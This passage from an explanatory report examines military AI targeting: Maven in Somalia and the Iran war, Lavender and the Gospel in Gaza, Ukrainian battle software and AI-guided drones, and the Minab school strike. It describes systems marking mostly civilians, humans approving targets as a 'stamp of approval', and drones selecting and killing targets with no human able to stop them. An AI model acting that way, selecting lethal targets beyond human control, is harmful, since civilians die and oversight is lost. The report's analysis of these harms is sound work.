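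Airwars and The Independent asked Central Command whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson replied that there was no indication that anyone had used AI in the targeting, but then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. The second answer makes the first weak evidence that AI was not used. It also suggests that Central Command could not compare the mistakes it made with Maven to those it made without it.

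Airwars could not make that comparison either, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Its study of Somalia therefore compares the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017 with the two years after. The study also appeared as The Intercept's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). Bot Mutiny summarises the counts, and the last row is calculated by dividing them.

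| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, roughly 35 more than before. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths came from the higher number of deaths per strike.

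Maven may have contributed to both changes, since its purpose was to find more targets faster. But other things changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and his administration loosened those rules. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased the deaths even without Maven.

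The study therefore shows an association between Maven's arrival and civilian deaths, but does not show that one caused the other. Its counts are minimums for strikes that observers attributed to the United States. The numbers are also so small that a few especially deadly strikes could change the rate. Comparing strikes made between the rule change and Maven's arrival with later strikes would help separate any effect of Maven from that of the rule change, although the first group would be small.

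Airwars found no evidence that Maven reduced harm, as its supporters claim such software does. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The Somalia figures do not support that claim, but they cannot disprove it either, because deaths might have risen even more without Maven. Records of which strikes used the software and what it displayed would allow a much better test.

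Manson's book suggests why the military tried Maven in Somalia early on. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told her that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. Manson writes that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high" there. The risks may have been lower for the Americans running the trial, but a mistaken strike was just as dangerous for Somali civilians.

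### A thousand targets in a day

The Iran war put far greater demands on the people who check targets. The United States and Israel began their attack on 28 February 2026, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The White House counted over 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, including more than 2,000 command-and-control sites and 1,500 air defence sites. Klare reports that, according to senior officials, Maven helped to identify the most important targets and choose the weapons. Hudson writes in a commentary that it supported almost all of the strikes. One strike on the first day hit a school in Minab, and a later section examines that strike.

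One thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Suppose an analyst needs two hours to check each target properly by finding recent imagery, comparing it with the target folder and looking for civilians nearby. The whole list then needs 2,000 analyst-hours. A team of 20 working 12-hour shifts supplies 240 hours a day, enough to check only 120 of the targets properly.

| What the headquarters insists on | What has to give |
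|---|---|
| 20 analysts, 1,000 targets, one day | Each target gets about 14 minutes |
| 20 analysts, two hours per target, one day | Only 120 targets get a full check |
| 20 analysts, two hours per target, 1,000 targets | The work takes more than eight days |
| Two hours per target, 1,000 targets, one day | The team grows to about 167 analysts |

The numbers are illustrative, and Central Command's real staff may be much larger. The headquarters could also concentrate its analysts' time on the riskiest targets. If they spent two hours on each of 100 buildings in crowded districts, they would have 40 hours left for the other 900 targets, or less than three minutes each.

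Studying targets in advance would relieve much of the pressure. Military planners had time before the war to study fixed sites such as air bases, so nobody had to investigate 1,000 new places in one day. The average pace was also slower than the first day's. Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 342 a day, which 57 analysts could check at two hours per target. But somebody still has to find out whether a site has changed since its folder was completed, which may have been years ago. Planners can do even less advance work on mobile launchers.

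Meanwhile, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the workforce of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90%, and Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one, according to a Politico report cited by Air Force Times. These staff did not necessarily check individual targets, but casualty assessments can reveal errors in target folders, and one person can investigate far fewer cases.

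Software could also shorten the two-hour check. If Maven cut it to 20 minutes, 28 analysts could cover all 1,000 targets in a day. Whether that would be safe depends on how the time was saved. Nothing important is lost if analysts no longer have to search five databases for a photograph. But if they also lack time to ask why children appear in the photograph, they may approve a strike that a slower process would have stopped.

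## Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

More than two years before the Iran war, Israeli intelligence officers ran short of time to check targets in Gaza. On 7 October 2023, gunmen led by Hamas, the group that governed Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted roughly 250. Israel responded with one of the deadliest bombing campaigns of this century. Gaza's health ministry, which does not separate civilians from fighters, counted more than 15,000 dead in the first two months. Officers found targets using decision-support systems that the military had built. The Gospel proposes buildings and other objects to attack, while Lavender reportedly scores people on how likely they are to be militants.

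Most of the public evidence comes from soldiers who spoke anonymously. +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew news site Local Call, relied on six intelligence officers. Two larger investigations followed in December 2024. The New York Times's *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials and on dozens of military records. The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people who knew the systems. As RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* also notes, nobody outside the military can fully verify these accounts without access to its software.

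### What each system reportedly does

The Gospel ("Habsora" in Hebrew) searches intercepted messages, satellite photographs and drone footage for signs of military sites. According to The Washington Post, one algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging when it buried rockets, reducing a week's work to 30 minutes. An analyst checks each site the system suggests, and a senior officer then adds it to the "target bank", a store of locations ready for attack.

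Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that the Gospel produced 100 a day. By 2 November 2023, the military had announced that the system had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. At Kohavi's rate, the Gospel could have produced only about 2,700 in the first 27 days of the war. Either its output had risen sharply, or it had assisted with many targets that officers already had.

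Lavender gives almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant, according to +972 Magazine's sources. They said it learns from data on known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller militant group. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant can raise the score, as can frequently changing phones or addresses. All of these have innocent explanations, especially in a war that drives families from their homes. One source said the training data included civil defence workers and objected because software trained on their contacts would be more likely to mark other civilians as militants.

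"Where's Daddy?" tracks people whom officers have selected and alerts an officer when one of them seems to have entered the family home. The sources said the military preferred to attack people there because homes were the easiest place to find them. One officer recalled adding about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped.

A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that phones changing hands caused most of Lavender's mistakes. For example, if a militant gave his old phone to his brother, Lavender could still link the phone to the militant. The tracking software could then report that the militant was at home when it was his brother, and the bomb would kill the brother and his children.

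### What the Israeli military confirms and denies

The Israel Defense Forces call the main allegations "completely false". In a statement updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes the Gospel as a tool that suggests objects for an analyst to research, and Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence. According to the IDF, neither may be the sole basis for a target. An analyst must identify each target, an intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to attack after weighing the expected harm to civilians from that strike. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) points out that the military does not appear to deny that technology helps it produce targets on a large scale.

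In reply to questions from The Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". This is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by an officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. In footage that +972 Magazine obtained, "Colonel Yoav" described software that rates people by their resemblance to known militants, and said the software had found Hamas missile commanders in 2021. He may have meant a different program from Lavender, but the unit evidently had software that made this kind of prediction.

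| Claim | Who supports it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The Gospel suggests objects to analysts | The military and both later investigations | Confirmed |
| Lavender holds data on suspected militants | The military; 16 soldiers and officials | Confirmed |
| Lavender scores people as likely militants | Anonymous sources in two investigations | Disputed |
| It marked about 37,000 people | Four anonymous sources | Disputed; the military denies having a kill list |
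| About 10% of those marked were not militants | Anonymous sources | Anonymous only; no published data |
| Reviews took some 20 seconds | One anonymous officer | Disputed |
| Officers could risk 15 to 20 civilian lives for a junior militant | Anonymous sources; military records for the figure of 20 | Well supported; the military confirms only that its rules changed |
| "Where's Daddy?" signalled when people were home | Anonymous sources | Anonymous only |

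The 20-second figure comes from B., who said he used the time only to check that the target was a man, since the armed wings have no women. He felt he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

The Washington Post's sources gave a much wider range for the time spent vetting a recommendation, from three minutes to five hours. About 300 soldiers did this work around the clock at the target centre early in the war. The military had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction. It cut this to one at the start of the war, and some soldiers attacked people without any. Kingsley also found that some officers confirmed a person as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in the armed wing, while three officers said a listing in Lavender was enough in their units.

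The 20 seconds B. reported were therefore probably the practice in some units and not a general rule. The military told The New York Times that relying on Lavender alone was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who did so. The written procedure may well have required proper checks that some units skipped.

The sources also disagree about timing. Several told +972 Magazine that about two weeks into the war, officers received blanket approval to use Lavender's lists. But another officer, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. If E. is right, the military may have attacked relatively few people solely because Lavender had marked them. The software marked 37,000 people at its peak, but the reports do not establish how many of them the military attacked.

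### How accurate software can mark mostly civilians

When militants are rare, software that sorts people into militants and civilians can classify nearly everyone correctly and still be wrong about most of the people it marks as militants. In a hypothetical population of 100,000, 2,000 people are militants and 98,000 are civilians. If the software marks 90% of the militants and wrongly marks 5% of the civilians, its list contains 1,800 militants and 4,900 civilians. It has classified about 95% of the population correctly, but about 73% of the people on its list are civilians.

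A fighter share of 2% is plausible. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* describes an intelligence list of 47,653 suspected militants, about 2% of Gaza's 2.3 million people. The share among men of fighting age would be several times higher. Checking that each target is a man would remove some of the mistakes. If half of the 4,900 civilians flagged by mistake were women, the check would still leave 2,450 civilian men alongside 1,800 fighters.

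Commanders can keep more civilians off the list by requiring a higher score, but then they miss more fighters. The following table illustrates this with the same invented population.

| Lowest score that marks a person | Fighters marked | Fighters missed | Civilians marked | Civilians as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 800 | 1,200 | 50 | 6% |
| 90 | 1,200 | 800 | 130 | 10% |
| 80 | 1,600 | 400 | 1,000 | 38% |
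| 70 | 1,800 | 200 | 4,900 | 73% |

Lowering the threshold also adds people who are much less likely to be fighters than those already on the list. Lowering it from 90 to 80 adds 400 fighters and 870 civilians. Lowering it from 80 to 70 adds 200 fighters and 3,900 civilians, so about 95% of the people added in that step are civilians.

The software cannot determine which of these lists is acceptable, because that depends on how many civilians a commander will put at risk to reach one more fighter. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," Colonel Yoav said in his lecture. Kahn and colleagues likewise attribute how officers used Lavender to the confidence levels commanders accepted. B. said that on days when too few people had a high enough score, "we attacked at a lower threshold". At times the list then included many police officers and civil defence workers.

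The 10% error rate reported for Lavender already accounts for the rarity of militants, because officers measured it by checking several hundred people the software had selected. If the rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 of them were not militants. But the sample is evidence only for the threshold in use at the time. In the invented example, officers who checked a sample at a threshold of 90 would find a 10% error rate. If their commander later lowered the threshold to 80, the real rate would be 38%, but officers would need a new check to find this out.

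The check also depended on who counted as a member of Hamas. If the checkers accepted a civil defence worker as an operative, they counted the identification as correct. An error rate for targets does not include the relatives and neighbours who die when a bomb hits a correctly identified man at home.

### What the orders did

At 1 p.m. on 7 October, Israel's military leadership gave mid-ranking officers the authority to attack even the lowest-ranking militants and to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. In earlier Gaza wars, according to Kingsley, officers often could not approve a strike unless they concluded that it would hurt no civilians. They could sometimes risk five lives, and only rarely ten or more. A second order, on 8 October, allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. The leadership removed that limit two days later.

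These orders came about two weeks before the reported blanket approval of Lavender, and officers could have carried them out without the system. The military also made warning shots optional and dropped one-ton bombs on targets that smaller munitions could have destroyed. When targeting senior commanders, it occasionally approved strikes that it expected to endanger more than 100 civilians.

Civilians also died because the military used a crude method to estimate how many people were in a building, a problem that even a perfectly accurate Lavender would not have fixed. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone use in each with its pre-war level. Officers then usually assumed that every building had emptied at the same rate as its sector. On 16 November 2023, a strike that the military said was aimed at a tunnel hit the Malaka family's house in Zeitoun, a district that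 most residents had left. The formula would have given an estimate of only a handful of people inside, but 52 relatives were sheltering there. Two surviving brothers say that at least 42 died.

Commanders also demanded more names. Officers used up much of the pre-war target bank within days. Five of them told The New York Times that many officers were encouraged to propose a set number of targets each day. B. recalled superiors shouting, "Bring us more targets."

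The software made it possible to meet that demand. To use invented numbers again, analysts who find 10 targets a day under a limit of five civilians per strike can put at most 50 civilians at risk each day. If software finds 50 targets a day, the maximum rises to 250. Raising the limit to 20 without the software gives 200, and doing both gives 1,000. When both change, it makes little sense to assign the software its own share of the risk, because each change makes the other more dangerous.

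Later events suggest that the orders mattered a great deal. From 5 November, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians when attacking low-ranking militants who posed no immediate threat. By late January, they needed it for nearly all strikes that endangered that many civilians. The military used almost 15,000 munitions a month in October and November but fewer than 2,500 a month from February to May, though it had the software throughout. However, by then it was also saving ammunition, and most residents had fled the homes its databases linked them to.

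Some officers defend the software. B. trusted a statistical method more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". The military told The Washington Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians and made targeting more accurate. It has not published figures that would let anyone check this. According to RUSI's commentary, the evidence points to speed more than accuracy. The Post also reported that internal audits had found errors in some of the language software, which missed Arabic slang.

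Senior commanders were poorly placed to correct for such errors. Reports to them did not indicate whether a recommendation came from a person or an algorithm, so they could not demand extra proof for the second kind. (A later section covers who is legally responsible when such a strike goes wrong.)

### Can lawful strikes cause too much destruction?

Even software that marked only lawful targets could make a war more destructive. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) summarises an argument he developed with Yuval Shany, a fellow Israeli law scholar. International humanitarian law forbids some attacks and permits others, but it never obliges an army to attack every lawful target. Armies have usually attacked far fewer targets than the law allows, sometimes for moral or practical reasons and sometimes because they could not find more.

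Decision-support software weakens that last limit. In Shereshevsky's illustration, analysts might find 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system finds 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. An army that attacks them all moves much closer to the most destructive war the law permits. Proportionality does little to stop this because officers apply it to one attack at a time. If 1,000 strikes are each expected to kill two civilians, each might be lawful, but together they would be expected to kill 2,000. Shereshevsky thinks the danger is greatest when hatred between the two sides has already weakened moral and practical restraint.

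Shereshevsky's argument about restraint would hold even if every officer checked every target carefully, so it differs from the worry that officers approve whatever the machine proposes. He doubts that this automation bias is as common as legal scholars assume, partly because he and two colleagues found no evidence of it in an experiment (covered in a later section).

Shereshevsky and Shany discuss one remedy, a stricter proportionality rule for strikes that rely on such software. The law could presume a strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, or allow these strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that states would struggle to agree on what counts as high value. An enemy might also hide more fighters among civilians if the civilians' presence made an attack illegal.

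The Gaza reports suggest two further problems with a legal threshold of five civilians. First, officers can come to treat a limit as an allowance. Michael Schmitt, a law scholar at West Point, told The New York Times that mid-ranking officers might have read the cap of 500 endangered civilians a day as a quota to fill. A threshold of five could likewise lead officers to approve any strike expected to kill four, even against a trivial target. Second, the rule would apply only to strikes that used the software, and Israeli commanders often could not tell which those were. It could not be enforced unless armies recorded how they had found each target.

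A more basic objection is that Israel might have destroyed as much of Gaza without AI. The leadership loosened its rules within hours of the attack, and air forces flattened cities long before software could generate targets. One of +972 Magazine's sources said the military also toppled evacuated high-rises for "deterrence", which required no list of suspects. If the target bank had run out, commanders might have bombed on weaker intelligence instead of slowing down. In that case, using the software could even have spared some civilians. Shereshevsky treats the question as open and calls for more research.

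Some evidence also suggests that the software made a difference. Two people familiar with the campaign told The Washington Post that AI refilled the target bank quickly enough for the bombing to continue uninterrupted. Kohavi's figures of 50 targets a year and 100 a day also support this, although the first is from peacetime and a wartime staff would have found more.

The objection is stronger for buildings than for people. An air force can destroy a district without knowing who lives there, but to attack thousands of junior militants at home, it needs their names, their addresses and a signal that they have arrived. Israel had not routinely tracked such men before the war, according to B., and analysts working by hand had managed lists of only a few dozen senior operatives. Without the software, Israel might still have destroyed as many buildings, but it would have struggled to attack so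 many low-ranking suspects at home with their families.

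## Battle software and AI-guided drones in Ukraine

Ukraine, which has been fighting Russia's full-scale invasion since February 2022, relies on many small drone and artillery crews connected by shared maps. One crew may attack a target within minutes of another crew reporting it, whereas Israeli officers in Gaza drew on a central bank of targets. Many of the Ukrainian crews' drones also carry software that completes an attack after the pilot has picked the target, and both Ukraine and Russia are testing drones that pick targets themselves.

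### Delta, Kropyva and GIS Arta

Delta is a decision-support system built around a digital map that troops can open on a phone, tablet or laptop. Volunteers developed it, and Ukraine's defence ministry took it over in 2023. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026) describes an attack that the two reporters watched from an underground command post. The screens showed live drone video, with green frames around Russian equipment, blue around Ukrainian forces and orange where friend and foe were hard to tell apart. Then a frame flashed red around a Russian soldier running along a line of trees. A duty officer entered his coordinates, and a marker appeared on the map that every nearby unit could see. Within minutes three attack drones were closing in. The first one missed, so the officer sent the location and a video of the attack to drone teams from two other units.

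Those teams had to rely on the officer's report and what they could see through their own cameras. Delta does let them check, because each object on the map comes with an image and the contact details of whoever reported it, according to *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). But Ukrainian troops were adding more than 600,000 enemy objects a month in 2024, about 14 a minute, and crews cannot have queried more than a few of them. Avengers, an image-recognition program, was detecting about 12,000 pieces of equipment a week by the ministry's count, so people probably still reported most of the objects.

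Kropyva is another map-based system that first became popular with artillery units. It shares data with Delta, but the two were not fully integrated in 2024. In August 2025 the defence minister ordered all levels of the armed forces to use Delta, though Janes noted that it might not become the main system. The minister credited Delta with helping to destroy more than 2,000 targets a day.

GIS Arta matches targets to guns, hence the nickname in the title of New America's *How Ukraine’s “Uber for Artillery” is Leading the Software War Against Russia*. For example, if an observer reports a mortar, and one of the three guns in range has no shells and another is busy, the software assigns the third. This saves the gunners time, but somebody still has to confirm that the object is a mortar and not farm machinery.

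Claims about the time these systems save vary widely. In August 2026 a battalion chief of staff in Ukraine's Khartiia Corps told Méheut and Konovalova that at least 20 minutes used to pass between a unit's report and the first artillery rounds, and that it now takes three to five. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes* repeated this artillery figure as one for drones. Deputy defence minister Yurii Myronenko told Business Insider, in a report that The Lowdown Blog (2025) reposted, that passing on a target's data once took up to 72 hours and that Delta had cut the cycle to about two minutes. This exaggerates the gain because it compares a worst case with a typical one. An unsigned web entry, *GrAI-assisted Artillery (GIS Arta)*, claims a cut from 20 minutes to under one. The battalion officer's figure is the most useful of the three because he described a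 specific interval that his own unit would have experienced.

### How a drone completes an attack

Ukraine's most common home-built attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers by watching video from its camera. Russian troops often protect valuable equipment with portable jammers, which broadcast strong radio noise on the drone's frequencies. These jammers reach 200 to 300 metres, so a pilot may lose control just before impact. Terminal guidance avoids this by letting a small computer on the drone fly the last stretch.

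CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes how a pilot uses VGI-9, a widely used drone guidance system. The pilot enters a PIN and flies the drone towards the target area. If jamming interrupts the flight, a cruise control holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has passed through the jammed area. The pilot then searches the video, which includes a magnified view, and locks on to a target, after which the software steers. The pilot can still make small adjustments while the link works, perhaps to aim at the thinner armour on a tank, but the drone continues without the pilot if the link fails.

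The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a similar module for $50 to $100. One algorithm follows the target in the video while another flies the drone. The software can fly the drone for the last 500 metres. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test that its reporters watched. The pilot locked on to an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road, then let go of the control stick, and the drone flew to the car by itself.

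Before locking on, the pilot has to decide what the object is, whether it is a lawful target and whether the risk to anyone nearby is acceptable. If the link then fails, the pilot cannot change that decision. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. The attack would continue even if soldiers beside a targeted lorry raised their hands in that time, or a civilian car pulled up next to it. Artillery crews cannot recall a shell either, so this loss of control is not new, but the distance over which it can happen has grown. The software can now lock on from about a kilometre away in combat and up to two in good conditions, compared with 300 metres in earlier versions. At two kilometres, the attack lasts 72 seconds and the pilot has to identify the target from a much less detailed picture.

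A pilot may not recognise the target that the AI marks. Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив»*, a report for Radio Svoboda, cites an enthusiastic user who says the AI can detect and mark a target from a kilometre away when the pilot may not see it. A pilot who confirms such a mark comes close to being the "human rubber stamp" that the ICRC warns about. Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025) describes a strike at 20 kilometres on "what appeared to be" a Russian tank. The pilot, known as Mex, said he could not have hit it without the software.

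### Hit rates and numbers

In interviews with CSIS, Ukrainian officers and companies that sell terminal guidance estimated that it raises the share of strikes that hit from 10–20% to 70–80%. Crews could then use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. CSIS describes strikes as three to four times more likely to hit, but the midpoints of its ranges imply a fivefold gain. Highly skilled pilots already hit 30–50% of the time by hand, so their gain would be closer to double. A strike counts as a hit if the drone lands within a reasonable radius of the target, so a hit may disable a tank without destroying it.

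Bohdan, a pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade, told Euromaidan Press that his unit had tested AI targeting and found it "still raw, unfinished tech". He said it struggled with vehicles driving over uneven ground. VGI-9, by contrast, can supposedly hit targets moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour. Both claims could be true, since a system that follows a car along a road may lose one that bounces and disappears behind bushes.

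Ukraine's use of AI-guided drones has grown quickly from a low base. It began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, estimated in Breaking Defense (2025) that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance. But in June 2025 Ukraine and Russia were still racing to develop the technology, according to *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025).

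By July 2026, Ukraine was using AI targeting on a large scale, which *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates to 2025 for FPV drones and 2026 for longer-range drones. Ukraine launched more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, and most of their strikes used AI guidance, according to a defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). The Hornet is an American-designed attack drone that costs about $6,000, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. By that count, Ukraine used as many Hornets in three months as the total number of AI-enhanced drones it planned to buy in 2024. However, it also makes millions of FPV drones a year, and nobody has published the share that carry terminal guidance.

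### Drones that choose their own targets

With terminal guidance, the pilot still chooses the target, at least formally. But in two reported attacks, one by Ukraine and one by Russia, people chose only a place, not a specific target.

| Drone | What a person chose | What the software chose | Could anyone stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FPV drone | The target and the whole flight | Nothing | Yes, while the link lasted; without it, the drone would probably miss |
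| FPV drone with terminal guidance | The target | The final flight path | Only while the link lasted |
| Russian Molniya, Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | A petrol station | The object to hit there | No |
| Ukrainian quadcopters, 2024 test | An area | Anything they detected in it | No |

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer, told New Scientist in June 2026 that ten quadcopters had searched for targets without any link to a pilot in a test two years earlier near Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. He said crews later flew other drones over the area and found that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Ukraine has not confirmed the test. Kokhanovskyy works in the industry that makes such weapons, and no other evidence of the deaths is public.

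The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is stronger, though most of it comes from Ukrainian officials. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a cheap Russian plywood drone, exploded near a petrol station in the city and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza (2026), summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the drone had a camera and an Nvidia minicomputer but no antenna. Nobody could therefore have steered it in flight, but this does not prove that it chose a target, because a missile flying to fixed coordinates needs no antenna either. The code on the computer is better evidence, because Ukrainian experts said it showed the types of object the drone was trained to attack. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but the article did not show the one that killed the three people.

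According to The Insider, the software was trained to recognise propane tanks, but the drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded there. The deaths thus resulted from both the failure in flight and the order to attack a petrol station in a city. A pilot aiming at the same tanks might have killed as many people, but a pilot with a working link could also have turned the drone away on seeing people nearby, which nobody could do here.

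Russia had reportedly been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Ukraine is also testing systems that select targets independently, in Crimea, according to former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov. No deaths have been reported from the Ukrainian tests. In March 2026, soldiers in the Khartiia Corps also said that their Bumblebee drones could recognise a target from a stored database and attack it with or without a pilot (LB.ua, *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо*, 2026).

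These projects do not fit easily with Ukraine's rules. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* explains that the defence ministry forbids fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets in the final stages. Small Wars Journal describes the rule as a ban on AI in the final stage of an attack, but that wording cannot be right, because the ministry itself describes drones that switch to autonomous control for the final approach, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026). Terminal guidance is compatible with requiring a person to verify the target, but the 2024 test, if it happened as described, was not.

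### Why developers keep a person, and what pushes against it

Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, gave Military Times a practical reason for leaving the strike decision to an operator. He said automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. The ministry, however, says Avengers can find camouflaged equipment and tell decoys from real targets. The two claims may describe different tasks, since Avengers searches thousands of video streams, while a drone has a small computer and a few seconds. Matviyuk's estimate is more relevant to a drone attacking alone.

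He also wants an operator to give the final command so that civilians do not come "under the blow". Software made by ZIR System, another Ukrainian company, can identify infantry, civilian cars and minivans, but recognising a minivan does not show whether soldiers or a family are inside. The software in the command post puts orange frames around people it cannot identify as friend or foe, which suggests that a drone hunting infantry on its own could also attack Ukrainian soldiers. Matviyuk thinks autonomous targeting works better in large offensives against targets in the open.

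Jamming is the most obvious pressure to let drones choose their own targets, but it does not by itself require this. Terminal guidance already lets a pilot choose the target before the link fails. Another solution is to connect the drone to its pilot by a thin optical fibre, which radio noise cannot disrupt. Both sides use such drones, and Russia is testing a fibre-optic Molniya, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026). The fibre also lets the pilot call off the attack until the last moment.

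Fibre does not solve Ukraine's shortage of people. Russia has far more soldiers, and Ukrainian officers told CSIS that their central aim is to replace people in combat with machines. Pilots are also in danger. The Pulitzer Center reports that Russian drones have become so numerous that getting a pilot into position is "a whole special operation". Terminal guidance helps because soldiers can learn to use it in half an hour to a day. That is enough time to learn to lock on, but probably not to learn to tell a decoy from a gun or a civilian van from a military one. American Patriot crews had a similar problem after the Army cut their training.

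Even with terminal guidance, a pilot has to search for each target. If that takes 20 minutes, a team of ten pilots can attack at most 30 targets an hour, however many drones it has. Drones that search for targets on their own would remove that limit, and some companies are working towards them. The Fourth Law hopes that pilots will eventually only have to launch a drone and mark a point on the map. Matviyuk also wants to use "the human element less and less". Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that officials at the press event where Kokhanovskyy spoke said the government was discussing with defence companies whether to relax its rules.

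## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. More than 150 people died, most of them children. People had chosen the target beforehand, unlike in the Russian drone attack in Zaporizhzhia, where software apparently picked the target. The missiles hit the building that officers had aimed them at, but the officers apparently believed it was still part of a naval base, as it had been until about ten years earlier.

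US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was using the Maven Smart System to plan its strikes that day. Officials, journalists and lawyers disagree about whether the software contributed to the deaths.

### From naval building to school

In 2013 the building belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and roads led to it from other parts of the base. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times and described by TribLive show that it was no longer connected to the base by September 2016. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) mentions a 2018 image with brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. More recent images also showed play areas and sports fields, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*.

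In 2019 an American analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, adds that the military reviewed the building several times without anyone updating the database.

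That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, although the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing faults in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. The problem also affected Syria, where some of the target data in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

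The blogger dolos, in *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, suggests how such a record could end up on a strike list. The whole compound probably had one entry in the database, and planners may have added an aim point on the building that later became the school to a contingency plan for fighting Iran's navy. When the war came, staff would have used that plan with the aim point still in it. This is conjecture, but it would explain why nobody had to make a new decision to attack the building.

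Old photographs are only a partial explanation. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the military used seven-year-old imagery. It would date from about 2019, after the football pitch and painted walls had appeared. If the picture was reasonably sharp, an analyst who studied it could have recognised a school. Either nobody looked closely, or those who did trusted the database description more than the picture.

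### The strike and the dead

In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran, which the Human Rights Council set up in 2022, published the fullest account of the attack. It found that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact", which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base next door. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), one missile struck the lower floor of the school between 10:30 and 11:30 local time. Shortly afterwards, a second struck the upper floor, where children had moved. Investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the base.

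Most accounts mention two missiles, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that three hit the compound. Both figures may be right if one of the three missed the school building. Between 170 and 264 pupils were present.

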